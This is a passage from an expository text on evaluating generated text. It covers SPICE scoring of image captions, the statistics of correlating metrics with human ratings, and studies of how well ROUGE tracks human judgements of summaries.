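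Two tuples match if their words have the same dictionary form or belong to the same set of synonyms in WordNet, a large lexical database. All elements have to match. Here (girl, on top of, court) fails against (girl, on, court), assuming WordNet does not treat the two prepositions as synonyms, which leaves five matches:

precision = 5/6 = 0.83

recall = 5/10 = 0.50

F1 = 2 × 0.83 × 0.50 / (0.83 + 0.50) = 0.63

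Anderson and colleagues decided against partial credit. They argue that relations such as "in" and "on" are so common in captions that a system should get no credit for identifying them correctly with the wrong objects.

This makes the central object very important. If the candidate has "boy" instead of "girl", four of its six tuples are wrong, because "boy" is also part of the tuples for young, standing and on top of. Only (court) and (court, tennis) still match, and F1 drops from 0.63 to 0.25. ROUGE-1 would fall by only a tenth, since one word in ten has changed. Using "kid" lowers the SPICE score as much as "boy" does, even though "kid" is correct, because WordNet does not list it as a synonym of "girl".

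### Why human captions score 0.074

In Anderson and colleagues' results for the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, human captions had the highest average SPICE score, 0.074 out of a possible 1. The best of the 15 systems scored 0.064, and a random entry scored 0.008.

The scores are low because each image had 40 references. Forty people mention many more things than one person can fit into a sentence, and all of them go into the merged graph. With M matching tuples, c tuples in the candidate and r in the merged references, the F1 formula simplifies, as it did for ROUGE, to:

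F1 = 2M / (c + r)

If a caption has six tuples and all of them match, a score of 0.074 means that the merged graph has about 156 tuples, or about four new ones per reference. Precision is then perfect and recall is 6/156, or about 0.04, so the caption would have needed more tuples to score higher. If only four of the six match, the same score means that the merged graph has about 102 tuples.

Scores computed with different numbers of references are therefore not comparable. Dos Santos and colleagues trained a captioner that scored 21.1 on COCO (0.211 on the scale used here) with five references per image. This is almost three times the human score, but the human score was computed with 40 references, so the difference does not show that the captioner was better than people.

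A large reference graph also changes which captions score well. As with added words in ROUGE, adding a tuple to a candidate raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of matching is greater than F1/2. At a score of 0.63, nearly one in three added tuples has to match, while at 0.074 one in 27 is enough. If the caption with six matches out of six gains a seventh tuple, its score falls from 0.0741 to 0.0736 if the tuple is wrong and rises to 0.086 if it is correct. With 40 references, SPICE therefore strongly favours detail, and mistakes hardly lower the score. This may partly explain why, among the metrics Anderson and colleagues compared, only SPICE tended to be higher for systems whose captions people found more detailed.

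### What SPICE gains over n-grams

Anderson and colleagues use two pairs of captions to show what is wrong with n-grams. One pair describes different pictures:

- A young girl standing on top of a tennis court.
- A giraffe standing on top of a green field.

The two captions share "standing on top of a", so their ROUGE-1 F-score is 0.63 and their ROUGE-2 is 0.47. According to the paper, CIDEr also gives them a high similarity. It should be lower than ROUGE's because "on top of a" is common in captions, but how much lower depends on the dataset. The pair should score zero on SPICE because every tuple contains at least one object, and "girl" and "court" do not match "giraffe" and "field".

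The other pair describes one picture:

- A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies.
- The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it.

The two captions have no word in common, so every score based on exact n-grams is zero. SPICE can do better, but perhaps not by much. It gets one match because WordNet lists "veggie" as a synonym of "vegetable", but WordNet has separate entries for "pot" and "pan", so SPICE can't match anything said about the pot. The example is therefore stronger evidence that n-grams fail than that SPICE succeeds.

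SPICE did almost as well without synonym matching in the COCO challenge, because at least one of the 40 references usually used the same word as the candidate. Anderson and colleagues expect synonyms to matter more when there are fewer references.

SPICE also has two practical advantages over CIDEr. It uses no statistics from the rest of the dataset, so it works on a single image. Its tuples are also readable, and the software, *Semantic Propositional Image Caption Evaluation (SPICE)*, can print the tuples it finds in each caption, so a developer can see why a caption scored low.

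### Separate scores for colour, counting and size

Because the tuples fall into types, SPICE can report a separate F-score for each. Anderson and colleagues did this for objects, relations and attributes, and used word lists to pick out attributes of colour, number (one to ten) and size. These are some of their results from 2015:

| Entry | SPICE | Objects | Relations | Colour | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
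| Human | 0.074 | 0.190 | 0.023 | 0.055 | 0.095 | 0.026 |
| MSR | 0.064 | 0.176 | 0.018 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Google | 0.063 | 0.173 | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Brno University | 0.053 | 0.144 | 0.012 | 0.055 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Random | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

MSR and Google are almost level overall, but MSR is far ahead on counting. Brno University's system is near the bottom overall but ranks second among the systems on counting, behind MSR. Seven of the 15 systems scored below the random entry on counting. Developers could not have learned about these differences in counting from CIDEr scores.

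In the colour column, MSR's system, which had specially trained detectors for nouns, verbs and adjectives, scored higher than people. People often leave colours out, and an F-score penalises omissions as well as errors, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the system recognised colours better.

### Parser errors

If the parser misreads a caption, SPICE scores a meaning that the caption does not have. Kilickaya and colleagues show a caption in which the parser labelled "swimming" as an object and "dog" as its attribute. In *FACTUAL*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) found that the parser labelled "rest" as an attribute of a tennis racket. They also note that parsers of this type extract a shirt from "without a shirt", so SPICE can count a match for an object that the caption describes as absent.

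Inconsistent parsing can lower a SPICE score even when each parse is reasonable. Li and colleagues found "tennis" parsed as an attribute in one graph and as part of an object's name in another. If the references in the example above gave the single object "tennis court", and the candidate still gave a court with the attribute "tennis", only three tuples would match, out of six in the candidate and nine in the references. F1 would fall from 0.63 to 0.40 with the captions unchanged.

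Kilickaya and colleagues tested several metrics on small changes to one caption. The reference caption described a man in a red life jacket sitting in a canoe on a lake.

| Candidate | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| a man wearing a life jacket is in a small boat on a lake | 2.19 | 0.40 |
| the same, with "guy" for "man" and "vest" for "jacket" | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| the same as the original, with "at sunset" added | 2.01 | 0.36 |
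| the original, reordered to begin "in a small boat on a lake" | 1.32 | 0.40 |

Replacing two words with synonyms removed most of the caption's CIDEr score and reduced its SPICE score to zero. Kilickaya and colleagues suggest that SPICE failed because of either parsing or synonym matching. Synonyms alone cannot explain a zero, since both captions still contain "lake", and a correct parse would have made it an object in both. Reordering the caption kept its meaning, and its SPICE score correctly stayed the same, while its CIDEr score fell by 40%.

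SPICE seems to gain less from a better parser than from a less strict way of matching tuples. When Li and colleagues replaced SPICE's parser with their own, its correlation with human ratings on Flickr8K rose only from 44.8 to 45.1. Their SoftSPICE metric, which replaces exact matches with a graded similarity between tuples, raised the correlation to 51.9.

The parser also limits SPICE to the languages it supports, whereas CIDEr needs only a way to split text into words. Dos Santos and colleagues could not compute SPICE for their Portuguese captions because the parser had no Portuguese version.

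### Longer descriptions

Anderson and colleagues built SPICE for single sentences, but newer models often write whole paragraphs. One solution is to parse each sentence separately and merge the graphs. *DiscoSG* (2025) describes four kinds of error that parsers make with longer texts: they lose track of what pronouns refer to across sentences, miss relations between distant parts of the text, miss implied information, or produce an incoherent graph. Even with GPT-4o as the parser, the error rate for distant relations was 81%.

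SPICE also has only one node for all objects of the same name, so it can't record which of them a detail belongs to. If a painting shows three men and one is pouring water, the graph contains (man, pour, water) whichever man it is. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) objects that SPICE ignores which object a detail belongs to, which is slightly too broad, because SPICE does separate objects with different names. A red car and a blue house give (car, red) and (house, blue), and swapping the colours would produce two errors.

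In an example from Ananthram and colleagues, one description of a painting correctly says that the figure on the right is pouring water, and another says that the central figure is. People preferred the correct description, but CIDEr and SPICE both scored the other one higher. Such mix-ups are rare in ten-word captions, which seldom have room to describe two men with different attributes, but the expert descriptions that Ananthram and colleagues collected average 251 words.

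### Fluency, and the authors' warning about gaming

SPICE discards a caption's wording, so it cannot detect bad grammar unless the grammar causes a parsing error. It also doesn't penalise repetition as CIDEr-D does, because the tuples form a set, and mentioning the girl three times produces the same (girl) tuple as mentioning her once.

In a section on "gameability", Anderson and colleagues warn that a system optimised for any metric may score high without producing captions that people would rate highly. With SPICE, they see a danger that a system will list objects, attributes and relations but neglect grammar. They write that SPICE assumes captions are well formed, and that where this is not true, an evaluation could add a measure of fluency such as surprisal, which is how unexpected each word is given the words before it.

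They left such a measure out of SPICE because they preferred a simple score that is easy to interpret. They thought a carefully tuned combination of metrics would probably work best for matching human judgement as closely as possible on a particular task. Other researchers later combined SPICE with CIDEr in a training target called SPIDEr, so that CIDEr's n-grams would keep the sentences readable.

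## How agreement between a metric and people is measured

The formulas of ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE show which mistakes each metric can make, but not how often those mistakes matter. To find out, researchers have people rate a set of outputs, score the same outputs with the metric, and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. The result depends heavily on how they do each step.

### Collecting the ratings

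Researchers first choose several systems and run them all on the same inputs. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, used three collections of rated summaries:

| Collection | Systems | Inputs | Human score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC'08 | 58 | 48 | overall responsiveness |
| SummEval | 16 | 100 | relevance |
| REALSumm | 25 | 100 | content units |

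TAC'08 comes from a 2008 evaluation in which each input was a group of documents. The other two collections use CNN/DailyMail articles.

People then judge the outputs, usually on a scale. Some raters are stricter than others, so a system can get a low average just because strict raters judged its outputs. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, describe how the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) dealt with this. Raters scored outputs on a slider from 0 to 100, and the organisers used control items to filter out unreliable ratings and standardised each rater's scores.

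In another design, raters choose the better of two outputs for the same input, so a strict rater and a lenient one can make the same choice. But the choice doesn't show whether either output is good, and comparing every pair takes many judgements, since 16 systems form 120 pairs for each input.

Raters can also split the reference into short statements, called content units, and count how many the candidate contains. "Police killed the gunman on Friday, and the mayor thanked them" might give three units: the killing, the day and the thanks. A summary with two of them scores 2/3. *QAPyramid* (2024) objects that the method lacks a systematic definition of a unit, so annotators divide the same reference differently. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* notes that unit counts also rely on the assumption that the reference contains the right content. ROUGE relies on the same assumption, so it may agree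 better with unit counts than with ratings based on the source document.

Before using the ratings, researchers check whether the raters agree with one another. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each label 95% of summaries as consistent with the source. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them by chance alone. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.16. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, discusses this effect of unbalanced labels and recommends reporting confidence intervals and patterns of disagreement along with the coefficient.

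### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Three correlation coefficients are in common use, all running from −1 to 1. Let x be the metric's scores and y the human scores for n items, which can be systems or single outputs. Pearson's r measures how close the points are to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

It uses the scores themselves, so ties need no special treatment.

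Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Tied items share the average of their ranks, so two items in joint second place both get 2.5. Without ties, and with dᵢ as the difference between an item's two ranks, the formula simplifies to:

rho = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's tau considers every pair of items. Let C be the number of pairs that the metric and people put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, tau is (C − D) / (C + D), so a tau of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of pairs. A tied pair counts towards neither C nor D. The two usual variants correct for ties differently, as the documentation of the Python library SciPy sets out:

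tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + Tᵧ))

tau-c = 2(C − D) / (n² × (m − 1) / m)

Tₓ is the number of pairs tied only in the metric's scores, and Tᵧ is the number tied only in the human scores. Pairs tied in both drop out of tau-b. In tau-c, m is the number of distinct metric scores or distinct human scores, whichever is smaller. If people use five values and the metric uses hundreds, tau-b can't reach 1 even when the metric never ranks a pair in the opposite order from people, but tau-c can.

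Ties are common in human ratings. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* that three raters using a scale from 1 to 5 can produce only 13 different averages. They put the share of ties in SummEval at 67% for consistency and 53% for fluency, but only 10% for coherence and 13% for relevance.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Metric P scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, which reproduces all the ties but reverses the best two. Metric Q scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which orders the best two correctly but gives different scores to the four that people rated equal.

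| Measure | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| tau-c | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.93 | 0.60 |

*Ties Matter* proposes pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a metric orders or ties as people do. P scores clearly higher on this measure, while Q scores higher on Pearson's r and tau-c. But rewarding ties makes sense only if the raters have no preference between the tied items. On a coarse scale, two summaries can both get a 4 even though the raters would prefer one.

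If all the scores for an input are equal, the correlation is undefined, and in practice researchers leave that input out of the average. *Ties Matter* showed that this practice can be used to inflate a metric's average correlation. Sorting one translation metric's scores into a few buckets raised its average considerably, because the scores became equal on inputs where they had correlated poorly with human judgements, and those inputs were left out.

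### The same scores at two levels

Suppose four summarisers each summarise the same five articles. Each cell in this invented table gives a human rating from 1 to 5, followed by the metric's score out of 100.

| System | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 30 | 2 / 20 | 4 / 40 | 1 / 40 | 2 / 20 | 2.0 / 30 |
| B | 3 / 20 | 1 / 50 | 2 / 20 | 4 / 30 | 1 / 50 | 2.2 / 34 |
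| C | 2 / 40 | 4 / 30 | 1 / 30 | 3 / 50 | 3 / 30 | 2.6 / 36 |
| D | 4 / 50 | 3 / 40 | 3 / 50 | 2 / 20 | 4 / 40 | 3.2 / 40 |
| tau | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The system-level correlation uses only the averages in the last column. The metric ranks the four systems in the same order as people do, so tau and rho are both 1, and Pearson's r is 0.97.

The output-level correlation is calculated separately for each article's summaries and then averaged over the articles. Here the average tau is 0.07. The metric orders 16 of the 30 pairs of summaries as people do, and random ordering would match people on about 15. For article 2, the metric gives its highest score to the summary that people rated worst.

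A metric ranks two systems more reliably when its scores are averaged over many articles, because its errors partly cancel while a real difference between the systems remains. Suppose one system's summaries deserve 2 points more than another's on every article, and the metric's error on each summary is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a single article, the metric ranks the two systems correctly 56% of the time. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of articles, so with 100 articles the metric ranks them correctly 92% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same system, such as a bias towards its usual summary length or phrasing.

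A similar gap appears in real data. Across six collections covering several kinds of text generation, Gao and colleagues estimated that ROUGE-1's average correlation with human judgements was 0.53 at system level, but −0.02 across outputs of the same system on different inputs.

There are three ways to compute an output-level correlation: within each input, within each system, or over all outputs pooled. In the invented table, Pearson's r is 0.08 for all three, but the results can differ widely. Similar names can also refer to different methods. "Group-by-item" in *Ties Matter* means within each input, whereas "item level" in Gao and colleagues' paper means within each system.

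Gao and colleagues also tested which combination of grouping and correlation coefficient ranks metrics most consistently. They repeatedly split the inputs in half and ranked 32 metrics on each half. The average tau between the two rankings was 0.77 with Pearson's r on pooled outputs and 0.49 with system-level Kendall. But consistency alone doesn't justify using pooled outputs to choose between systems.

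### What makes a correlation look too good

With few systems, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. A metric that ordered four systems at random would get a tau of at least 0.67 one time in six. Mathur and colleagues found an example among German–English translation systems. BLEU's correlation with the human scores was 1 for the systems that people ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four, which include three of the same systems.

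One very bad system can also raise Pearson's r, because almost any metric will give it a low score and the resulting point dominates the formula. Among 22 English–German systems, two were far from the rest. Mathur and colleagues recomputed the correlations without them:

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

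Outliers made YiSi-2 look like a good metric, although it could not rank the other 20 systems at all. An outlier can also lower a metric's correlation with human scores. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a bad system a very high score, and its correlation was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human scores alone, by their distance from the median. They warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because that could hide a metric's worst mistake.

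Kendall's tau limits the influence of outliers but doesn't eliminate it. Two outliers among 22 systems are involved in 41 of the 231 pairs, and most of those pairs are easy to order. Rank correlations also penalise a metric for swapping two systems that are almost equally good, which led WMT to switch from Spearman to Pearson in 2014. *Ties Matter* recommends reporting both Pearson and Kendall when both the order and the size of the differences matter.

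How outputs are sampled can also make comparisons easier. REALSumm chose summaries to cover a range of automatic scores, while SummEval sampled them at random. A deliberate mix of good and bad summaries is easier to rank, and Deutsch, Dror and Roth suspect that this is why metrics correlate better with human judgements on REALSumm. Another possible reason is that REALSumm's unit counts rely on references, as ROUGE does. For captions, mismatches with the image are similarly easy to detect, and researchers can measure how well a metric detects them separately from how well it ranks the remaining captions.

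### Confidence intervals for summarisation metrics

A correlation computed from 16 systems and 100 articles is an estimate that would change with different systems or articles. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) measured this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew systems and articles at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, and then recomputed the correlation. They repeated this process many times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

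Resampling only articles shows how the correlation might vary for the same systems, but people use metrics on new systems. To compare the methods, the researchers split both systems and articles in half, computed a 95% interval on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation from the other. It should do so about 95% of the time. For system-level correlations of one metric, intervals from resampling both systems and articles contained the other half's correlation 82%, 98% and 94% of the time on the three collections. Intervals from resampling only articles did so 58%, 70% and 68% of the time, so they were much too narrow.

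The better method produced very wide intervals. For ROUGE-2, the interval for system-level tau was 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC'08 and −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval. The researchers calculate from the SummEval interval that ROUGE-2 could order anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs differently from people. They think the true figure is probably not at either extreme, but these data could not rule out that ROUGE-2 ranks recent summarisers no better than chance.

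Two metrics can differ in quality even when their confidence intervals overlap, because both are tested on the same summaries and ratings. Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared metrics with a permutation test. The test puts the two metrics' scores on the same scale, then swaps them for each summary with probability one half. If random swaps often produce a difference in correlation with human ratings as large as the real one, the real difference may be due to chance.

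One study checked the permutation test on a case where the better metric was known in advance, by comparing ROUGE-1 with a version that scored only a random part of each candidate summary. The permutation test detected the difference more often than the alternatives. Williams' test, which Graham had used to compare versions of ROUGE, almost never detected it.

In the permutation test on real metrics, no metric consistently beat every version of ROUGE, though BERTScore and QAEval did in some settings. QAEval generates questions from the reference and checks how many the candidate answers correctly. ROUGE itself did well on REALSumm. A new metric with a slightly higher correlation than ROUGE may therefore be no better.

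### Scoring the whole test set

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, by the same three researchers, proposed two changes to how system-level correlations are calculated. One is to average the metric's scores over the full test set, while still averaging the human ratings over only the articles people rated. People can rate summaries of only about 100 articles per system, and earlier studies had averaged the metric's scores over those same 100. But papers report ROUGE on the full CNN/DailyMail test set of 11,490 articles.

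Scoring over a hundred times as many articles reduced the variance of the metric's averages by around 99%, as expected. The metric's ranking of systems then barely changed from one random sample to the next. With only the rated articles, the rankings from two random samples typically had a tau of 0.6 to 0.8.

Scoring the full test set narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm when the researchers resampled only articles. However, their earlier study had found that intervals computed this way are too narrow for new systems. When they resampled systems as well, the reductions were 14% and 12%. Scoring the full test set takes little effort and is worth doing, but it leaves most of the uncertainty in the correlations.

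Some of the uncertainty in measured agreement comes from the human ratings. When systems were ranked by human ratings on two random samples of 100 articles, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of at most about 0.85, so the second sample would reverse the order of at least 7% of the system pairs. The researchers think collecting enough ratings to fix this may be too expensive, and suggest training raters better or improving the rating protocol.

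### Testing only close pairs of systems

The other proposal concerns which systems to compare. A standard system-level tau counts every pair, including pairs 5 or 10 ROUGE points apart. New summarisers on CNN/DailyMail typically beat the previous best by about half a point of ROUGE-1. The researchers therefore computed tau using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by no more than a set amount. These are their results for ROUGE-1:

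| Pairs included | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| At most 0.5 points apart | 0.08 | 0.0 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.73 means that ROUGE-1 and people rank about 86% of pairs the same way, while 0.08 means 54%. Most of ROUGE's apparent success came from easy comparisons that researchers rarely need to make. BERTScore's tau on SummEval fell less sharply, from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the 20% with the closest scores.

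The near-zero figures are very imprecise. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and only about 24 of them are within half a point. Even if those pairs were independent, which they are not, a tau of 0.08 from 24 pairs would be compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.5. The human ratings may also be too noisy to separate such similar systems. If the human order of two systems is largely chance, even a perfect metric would often disagree with it. The researchers acknowledge both problems and recommend having people directly compare the outputs of closely matched systems.

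Despite these limits, the result undermines the usual argument for ROUGE. A correlation of 0.73 over all pairs is little help in judging whether a gain of half a point is real, and the best available estimate is that such a gain is hardly informative. Larger gains are more reliable, and the researchers expect steady increases in ROUGE over several years to reflect better summaries on average.

### Why agreement between raters is not a ceiling

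A metric can agree with people more closely than two people agree with each other, though papers often compare the two and treat agreement between people as the best possible result. If two raters each independently give the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time, they agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. A metric that was always right would agree with each of them on 80%.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed that a model can agree with human raters more than the raters agree with each other. They simulated raters who followed the same rule but made random errors. A model trained on the raters' labels agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, while the raters agreed with each other at 0.16, because the model learned the rule without copying the errors. The paper also cites an earlier review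 that found 20 real systems with higher agreement than the human raters. Rater agreement still correlated with the model's performance at 0.48 across simulations, so low agreement is a reason to expect weaker performance.

The real ceiling depends on how many raters contribute to the human score. If any two raters correlate at r and their errors are independent, a perfect metric's correlation with the average of k raters would be:

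ceiling = √(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) offers unusually good data, because 80 trained raters scored each of 140 speech recordings. Pairs of raters correlated at only 0.39 on average, and single raters correlated with the average of all 80 at about 0.6. A perfect scorer could reach a correlation of 0.99 with that average. With three such raters, which is more typical for summaries, the formula puts this ceiling at about 0.81. A metric that reached 0.7 would be well above the correlation between two raters but still below the ceiling.

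A fair human baseline compares each rater with the average of the others. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model judge labelled 168 images. The judge's kappa with the majority label was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two people. That comparison favours the judge, because a majority label contains less random error than one person's label. The correlations are a fairer test, with each person correlating with the average of the other three at 0.59 to 0.66 and the judge with the average of all four at 0.70. So the judge was probably about as reliable as one more human rater, or slightly better.

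## How well ROUGE tracks human judgements of summaries

Studies of ROUGE have found correlations with human judgements ranging from zero to 0.99. The highest correlations come from tests in which people judged how much of a reference summary each system covered, and in which the systems differed widely in quality. The lowest come from comparisons of individual summaries that are all fairly good.

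### Lin's tests on DUC data

Lin (2004) tested 17 versions of ROUGE on three years of DUC evaluations. Human judges had estimated what percentage of one reference summary's content each system's summary covered. Lin averaged these estimates for each system and correlated the averages with ROUGE scores. The table gives Pearson's r for ROUGE computed with one reference, without stemming and with stop words kept.

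| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
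| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The 2002 correlations for single articles are almost perfect. Even ROUGE-9, which counts runs of nine words, reached 0.97.

The correlations are much lower for summaries of groups of articles. With 14 systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.53 to differ significantly from zero, so the 2001 figures for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L could be due to chance. Lin suspects that about 30 summaries per system were too few for stable human averages. The correlations were higher in 2002, when judges read 59 summaries per system, which fits that explanation. A group of articles also contains more facts to choose from, so two good summaries of it probably have less in common.

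In some tasks, ROUGE's correlation with human judgements depended heavily on its settings. Deleting stop words raised ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.48 to 0.86 for summaries of groups of articles in 2001, but lowered it from 0.96 to 0.90 for the ten-word summaries. Adding reference summaries usually helped, though often only slightly. Using three references instead of one raised ROUGE-2's correlation from 0.84 to 0.87 for single articles in 2001, and using four raised it from 0.69 to 0.79 for groups of articles in 2003.

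Lin's judges compared each summary with a reference, not with the article, so a summary that covered the whole reference and added an invented fact would still get a coverage score of 100%. The 0.99 correlation is therefore evidence that ROUGE can rank systems by how much reference content they cover, which is narrower than ranking them by quality.

### Four years of TAC evaluations

The Text Analysis Conference (TAC) took over from DUC in 2008 and kept the same human evaluation from year to year. Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization*, used its data from 2008 to 2011. Each year, 43 to 58 systems summarised 44 to 48 groups of news articles, and each group had four references. Assessors gave two scores:

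- Pyramid: the share of important content in the summary, where a fact counts for more if several of the reference writers included it.
- Responsiveness: how well the summary meets an information need that the assessors read beforehand. They saw no references for this score, and confusing writing could lower it.

For every pair of systems, the study checked whether the one people rated higher also had the higher ROUGE score. ROUGE-2 with stemming agreed with Pyramid on 89% of pairs and with responsiveness on 83%. If there were no ties, these figures would correspond to a Kendall's tau of 0.78 and 0.66. The closer agreement with Pyramid is to be expected, since both Pyramid and ROUGE use references.

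Agreement was lower on whether each difference was statistically significant. ROUGE-2 showed 91% of the significant differences that Pyramid showed, but it also showed a significant difference in 32% of the cases where Pyramid showed none. For responsiveness, that figure was 40%. The two scores differed significantly in opposite directions for less than half a percent of pairs.

ROUGE-2 was less good at comparing automatic summaries with human ones. Human summaries were nearly always significantly better, but ROUGE-2 detected only 75% of those differences, while ROUGE-1 detected 91%. Human summaries probably share important words with the reference but combine them differently, which ROUGE-2 penalises more than ROUGE-1 does. No single version of ROUGE was best at both comparisons.

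Owczarzak and colleagues point out that the 89% comes from a set of systems that included some very good and some bad ones. When two systems were less than 1.3 ROUGE-2 points apart, ROUGE-2 ranked the worse one higher about half the time. When they were more than 4 points apart, it always ranked them correctly. This is a good reason to use ROUGE early in development, when a team wants to discard clearly inferior systems and cannot pay assessors to read every system's output.

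In 2011 TAC also invited researchers to submit better metrics. Only ROUGE-BE, one of the organisers' baselines, agreed with Pyramid significantly more often than ROUGE-2 did when comparing pairs of systems. ROUGE-BE compares grammatically related words instead of adjacent ones. It and three of the submissions beat ROUGE-2 at predicting responsiveness.

### Graham's 192 versions of ROUGE

Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, objected that earlier studies had tested few versions of ROUGE and had mostly judged them by coverage. Coverage is a form of recall, so it favours metrics based on recall. It also ignores how well the summary is written and the order of its content, so reversing a summary's sentences would not change its coverage score.

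Graham therefore used the DUC 2004 data, in which assessors had also graded each summary from A to E on seven questions of linguistic quality. The human score was the average of coverage and linguistic quality. There were 192 versions of ROUGE, one for each combination of eight ways of counting n-grams; stemming or no stemming; stop words kept or removed; precision, recall or F-score; and the mean or median over summaries.

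The ROUGE variants' correlations with the human score ranged from 0.29 to 0.79. For the F-scores that papers usually report, without stemming and with stop words kept, the correlations were 0.64 for ROUGE-1, 0.75 for ROUGE-2 and 0.59 for ROUGE-L. BLEU, which summarisation researchers had largely ignored, had the highest correlation at 0.80, but its lead over the best ROUGE variant was not significant.

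The next table shows how much depends on the human score. All ROUGE-2 rows except the first keep stop words and use no stemming.

| Metric | Average of both | Coverage only | Linguistic quality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-2 precision, stemmed, no stop words | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE-2 F-score | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-2 recall, median over summaries | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

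All four metrics correlate much better with coverage than with linguistic quality. A researcher would choose recall over precision if only coverage mattered, but would choose precision if the quality of the writing mattered too.

Graham recommends the precision version in the second row and concludes that the vast majority of the best versions use precision. But in the paper's own breakdown, about 80 of the 192 versions were statistically tied for best, and only 52.5% of those used precision, while 25% used the F-score and 22.5% used recall. With so many ties, the top version may rank first partly by chance, and a different one might come first on another year's data.

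The paper also criticises ROUGE-2 recall with stemming, the setting that Owczarzak and colleagues had recommended. A later comparison of twelve systems had used this setting with the median over summaries, which correlated with human judgements at only 0.67, significantly below the best. With the mean over summaries, the same setting reached 0.71 and was statistically tied with the best.

The choice of ROUGE version could change which system ranked first. When Graham rescored the twelve systems with the recommended precision version, the fourth-place system moved to first and the second-place system fell to seventh. The paper gives no human ratings of these systems that could settle which ranking is right.

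### Do metrics fail on good summaries?

By the late 2010s, neural summarisers usually wrote better summaries than the DUC and TAC systems. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, argued that the human ratings of the older summaries were therefore a poor guide to how metrics would perform on the new systems. Metrics that gave similar results on the average summaries in the old data gave very different results on the better ones. At least some of the metrics must have been scoring good summaries badly, but new human ratings were needed to identify which.

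In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiments and found that metrics disagree within any narrow range of scores, including among bad summaries. They argue that this happens because summaries with similar scores are similar in quality and therefore hard to rank.

The correlation between a metric and true quality can fall by about half when only the best systems are compared, even if the metric's errors stay the same size. Suppose a metric's score is a system's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If true quality varies between systems with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 2 / √(2² + 1²) = 0.89. If only the best systems remain and their quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²) = 0.45.

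A low correlation among good systems therefore doesn't prove that a metric has become worse at judging summaries. But the metric still can't reliably compare today's systems, because the differences that matter have become smaller than its errors.

### SummEval: experts who read the article

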